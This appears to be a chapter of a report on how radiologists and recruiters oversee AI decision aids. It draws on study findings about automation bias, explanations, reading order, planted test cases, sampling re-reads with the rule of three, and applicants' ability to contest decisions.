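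The main drawback of reading each image twice, first without AI and then with it, is the time it may take. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in reading time, which averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, but individual readers varied so much that the test could easily have missed one. Michael Bernstein, who studies how jurors judge radiologists, told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that reading images twice will take longer but will reduce legal liability. His team asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 74.7% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, with AI, and 52.9% if she had first read it without AI. If real juries react the same way, radiologists who read scans twice would have less reason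 to follow every AI flag just to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nobody knows yet whether a first reading without AI protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Having reviewers write down their judgment before seeing the AI's output is useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Once an imaging department knows the correct diagnosis, it can count how often readers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they did the reverse. An employer in Colorado could use such a record to show that a recruiter had reached her own view of an applicant. But a recruiter who reads every application before seeing its score saves no reading time, so most employers would probably do this for only a sample of applications.

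### Explanations

A score alone gives a reviewer nothing to check. An explanation might show that the AI relied on something irrelevant, which would help the reviewer decide when to overrule it.

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an early experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest x-rays with simulated AI advice that was right three-quarters of the time. Some physicians saw a box around the area that had led to the advice, and others saw a similar image from an earlier case.

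| | Box on the image | Similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physician right when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes cut the introduced-error rate from 14.7% to 7.2%. The correction rate was about a quarter with either kind of explanation. Boxes therefore seem to have reduced under-reliance without helping physicians catch the AI's errors. Physicians also tended to trust advice with a box more quickly, whether or not it was right. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

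Pesapane's experiment did include advice without explanations, and its results were more encouraging. In a further round, the radiologists saw heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI. The share of cases in which they followed wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. AuntMinnieEurope's headline about AI making errors "more persuasive" refers to confident AI advice in general, not to the heatmaps.

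Part of this improvement may have come from practice, because each radiologist read the same 200 mammograms three times, always with the heatmaps last. In his essay for trainees, Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows which areas of the image the AI used but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

Language models can also explain a diagnosis in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed 20 patients from CT or MRI images and a short history. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning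 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Neither of the other formats significantly improved accuracy.

The ranked list was the most dangerous format. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

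The researchers' figures only partly support their belief that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. Radiologists adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with a diagnosis alone (25% to 31%). When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it was faulty. Radiologists who were checking the steps should have hesitated more over faulty ones.

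People without medical training seem more likely than physicians to be misled by an AI's written explanations. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI advice lowered the lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. Physicians were better at resisting wrong explanations, but adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not help them further. People often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

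A recruiter filling a technical post she doesn't understand may be closer to the lay participants than to the physicians, because she can't tell whether a fluent explanation of a score is correct.

Explanations also help less when the AI has missed something. In an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest x-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. They detected 90.4% of the diseased cases either way, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. When the AI marks a spot and explains why, a radiologist can look there and see that nothing is wrong, but the explanation can't point to a nodule the AI missed.

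### Prompts, checklists and records

Some reviewers accept an output without thinking about it. Designers have tried to prevent this with *cognitive forcing*, which makes people deliberate before they can act. For example, the software may show its answer only on request or after a delay. Fogliato and colleagues report that such measures have improved decisions and reduced reliance on AI, but people needed more time. A radiologist with a long worklist could resent the delay. In hiring, Wilson and colleagues tried giving participants an implicit association test before the screening task, with uncertain results.

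A checklist is a milder kind of prompt. Paul Yi, a senior author on the experiment with 220 physicians, says that a fixed routine reduces the variation that can lead to mistakes, and that an AI result can disrupt that routine (Duboust, *Study cautions radiologists not to over-rely on AI tools for diagnosis*). A checklist might require a radiologist to look behind the ribs on every film, whether or not the AI has marked anything there. Yi expects future checklists to include the AI.

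How a hospital stores the AI's output may matter too. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to judge from 90 chest x-rays whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Each radiologist read the films four times under different conditions. The researchers supplied the AI results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists that they would either keep the AI's result in the patient's file or delete it. In the last session, they also drew a box around anything the AI had called abnormal. The table shows how often the five radiologists in the analysis were wrong on those 12 films.

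| | Missed cancers (4 films) | False alarms (8 films) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised significantly fewer false alarms when they expected the researchers to delete the AI's result. They also had fewer misses, but that difference was not significant. Radiologists may feel safer disagreeing with the AI when no lawyer can later find the disagreement.

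Radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers with boxes. This is surprising because films on which the AI missed the cancer have no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other films saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for those without one. But five radiologists reading four films produced only 20 readings, and the improvement amounts to two or three of them. The session with boxes also always came last.

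If a department deleted the AI's output to make disagreement easier, it could no longer work out how many of the AI's errors its radiologists correct, or why a particular patient came to harm. Pesapane instead recommends writing a one-line note every time the radiologist overrules the AI or the AI overrules her. After a year, he writes, the notes describe where the tool fails in that department, which no published study can show. This record would be easier to keep if managers promised not to hold reasonable overrides against anyone.

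### Dividing the cases

Reviewers who must approve every output may end up approving them all without looking properly. One remedy is to give them fewer cases to review. A radiologist with 500 minutes to review 1,000 films has 30 seconds for each. If the AI alone reports the 600 films it rates most likely to be normal, she has 75 seconds for each of the other 400.

The drawback is that nobody can correct an error among the 600 films. Suppose three of them are abnormal, and a 30-second look would have caught one. The division is still worthwhile if the radiologist uses the extra 45 seconds per film to find more than one additional abnormality among the 400. It also makes responsibility clearer, because no radiologist signs a report she barely read. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this kind of division.

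Screening programmes that use two readers can also replace one of them with AI and have other people settle any disagreement. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI read every examination so that researchers could compare different pairs of readers. Replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent human readings and kept cancer detection about the same, but 38% more cases needed arbitration. If a programme had previously sent 50 of every 1,000 examinations to arbitration, it would need 1,000 fewer readings and 19 more arbitrations per 1,000 examinations.

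This arrangement keeps the advantage of an unaided reading, since the radiologist forms her own view. It avoids the main weakness by having others decide when the AI disagrees, so she doesn't have to overrule herself.

The same paper reports a test in which a radiologist read second and could see the first reader's opinion. Final decisions were less accurate when the first reader was an AI (80.8%) than when it was a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. But the second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI, perhaps because radiologists find it easier to contradict software than a colleague.

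Employers could also divide cases so that people decide the rejections, where they now have the least control. Software would forward the strongest applicants, and recruiters would read the rest. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, recruiters would spend 30 hours reading 900 applications at two minutes each. Few employers would accept that for a single vacancy, but some might have recruiters read the applications just below the cut-off.

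### Inserting cases with known answers

Hospitals and employers need to know whether their reviews work, however they organise them. A hospital could add old films with known diagnoses to the ordinary worklist, each paired with a deliberately wrong AI output, and count how many of the errors its radiologists correct. If they correct 40 of 100, the correction rate is about 40%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

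Testing radiologists with planted errors is slow if the planted films are rare enough not to disrupt the work. At one in every 200 films, a department that reads 500 a day would need 40 days to collect 100 results. Staff must also remove each planted report before anyone acts on it. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since radiologists might catch crude errors and still miss subtle ones. The method also gives radiologists practice in finding misses, and they can learn straight away when they have overlooked one.

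An employer could do the same without knowing who would make the best employee. It could invent an applicant who plainly meets every requirement, label the application "do not recommend" and put it in the batch. If the recruiter rejects the application unopened, the employer knows her review is a formality. Recruiters may dislike being tested in secret, so an employer should at least tell them it uses such tests.

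### Re-reading a sample of automatic reports

Planted cases can't measure errors in automatic "normal" reports, because no radiologist reads those films. Measuring these errors requires the method that Nash and colleagues propose, in which radiologists re-read a random sample with the AI's result hidden. Re-reading can reveal a fault within weeks, whereas a programme that waits for interval cancers relies on a lagging indicator, which Chin and colleagues list among the ways that sensing can fail.

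Suppose a radiologist re-reads n randomly chosen reports and all of them are correct. The true error rate could still be above zero. If a share m of all such reports is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − m) to the power n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

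For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, which gives m ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of n reports, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean re-readings needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

A single error among 600 reports raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.5% to about 0.8%. Rarer errors require much larger samples. In the German screening study, radiologists found cancer in about 0.013% of the examinations that the software had tagged as normal. To show that its error rate was lower than that, a programme would need to re-read about 23,000 examinations and find no errors.

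Re-reading also takes time. In the earlier example the software cleared 1,808 films, so re-reading 600 of them would use up a third of the time saved. A smaller sample is enough to detect a serious fault. In the same example, a new x-ray machine raised the number of missed patients from eight to 40, which would have raised the number of misses in a random sample of 200 films from about one to about four.

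The radiologist who re-reads the films also makes mistakes. Studies cited in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* found that radiologists disagree on 1% to 3% of films in an ordinary mix of cases. Re-reading 600 films would produce six to 18 disagreements even if the software had made no mistakes, and the hospital would need a third reader or a CT scan to settle them. The radiologist will overlook some abnormal films too. If she finds only 90% of them, re-reading 600 films without finding an error shows only that the software's error rate is below about 0.56%.

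### Assessing rejected applicants without the score

An employer can review rejected applications in much the same way. It would mix a random sample of them with an equal number of forwarded applications, remove the scores and ask recruiters to rate them all. Recruiters who knew which applications the tool had rejected might simply agree with it.

In the example with 1,000 applicants, the tool left out 900 people, 40 of them suitable. A random sample of 90 of those left out would contain about four suitable people. Finding four would be consistent with a true total of about ten to about 100, so the employer could learn little from a single vacancy. By pooling ten similar vacancies, it could narrow the estimate to between roughly 30 and 50 per vacancy. Rating 180 applications for each vacancy would take six hours at two minutes each.

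The recruiters' ratings are only opinions. An employer would learn more by interviewing the sampled applicants, and most by hiring some of them. Even reviewing only the written applications has some immediate benefit, because suitable people in the sample get a second chance.

### A say for the patient or applicant

All these methods improve the work of the person who uses the AI. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on human oversight is wrongly centred on that person. Much of it examines whether a physician or recruiter exercises sound judgement with AI support. Ji thinks it should also examine whether the person subject to that judgement "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" the decision.

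To contest a decision, patients and applicants need to know that an AI took part, learn the reasons for the result, and get a review that can change it. Contesting decisions is likely to correct more errors in hiring than in imaging. Applicants can point out what a summary of their application left out, but patients usually can't judge an x-ray and may feel well even with an early cancer.

The most useful explanation of a decision is often what would have changed the result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Ji describes later work on *recourse* (a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision), which adds that the change must be within the person's power. An applicant can earn a forklift certificate, for example, but can't become ten years younger, although an explanation that cites age might be valuable evidence in court. A drawback for employers is that applicants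 who know what raises a score can tailor their applications to it.

Ji objects that recourse comes too late, because it only offers a person a better route to a goal that AI may already have influenced, for instance by affecting which careers seemed realistic to her. This is a fair criticism of career advice from AI, but it matters less to someone who wants a particular job and has lost it because of a faulty summary. The timing of the review matters more to her, because even a successful appeal cannot get her the job if the employer has already filled it. Ji proposes that institutions acknowledge and repair the alternatives that a failed decision has closed off. An employer could do this by guaranteeing the applicant an interview for the next similar vacancy.

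The other methods are still necessary under Ji's argument, because an appeal depends on the judgment of the person who hears it, and a reviewer who defers to the AI the first time may do so again. Pesapane adds that radiologists should be ready to say more than "yes" when a patient asks whether a computer read her mammogram.

### Tests at work and tests in experiments

The strongest evidence from real workplaces concerns how cases are divided. The Swedish MASAI trial changed how many radiologists read each mammogram in real screening. ScreenTrustCAD also took place in real screening, but two radiologists still read every examination, so its result for one radiologist with AI comes from comparing readings, not from working with fewer readers. The German study, also in real screening, tested alerts that appear after a radiologist's reading.

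Researchers have tested explanations, reflection prompts, deleted records and the order of reading mainly in experiments that did not affect patient care. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that direct evidence from breast imaging workflows is limited. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies still evaluate algorithms without the radiologists who use them.

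Evidence from hiring is scarcer. In the experiment by Aka and colleagues, recruiters seldom opened the interview videos and transcripts, which suggests that providing such material is not enough if recruiters have no time or reason to look at it. No published trials appear to have tested planted applications, blind ratings for a random sample of rejected applicants, or appeals against an AI-assisted rejection.
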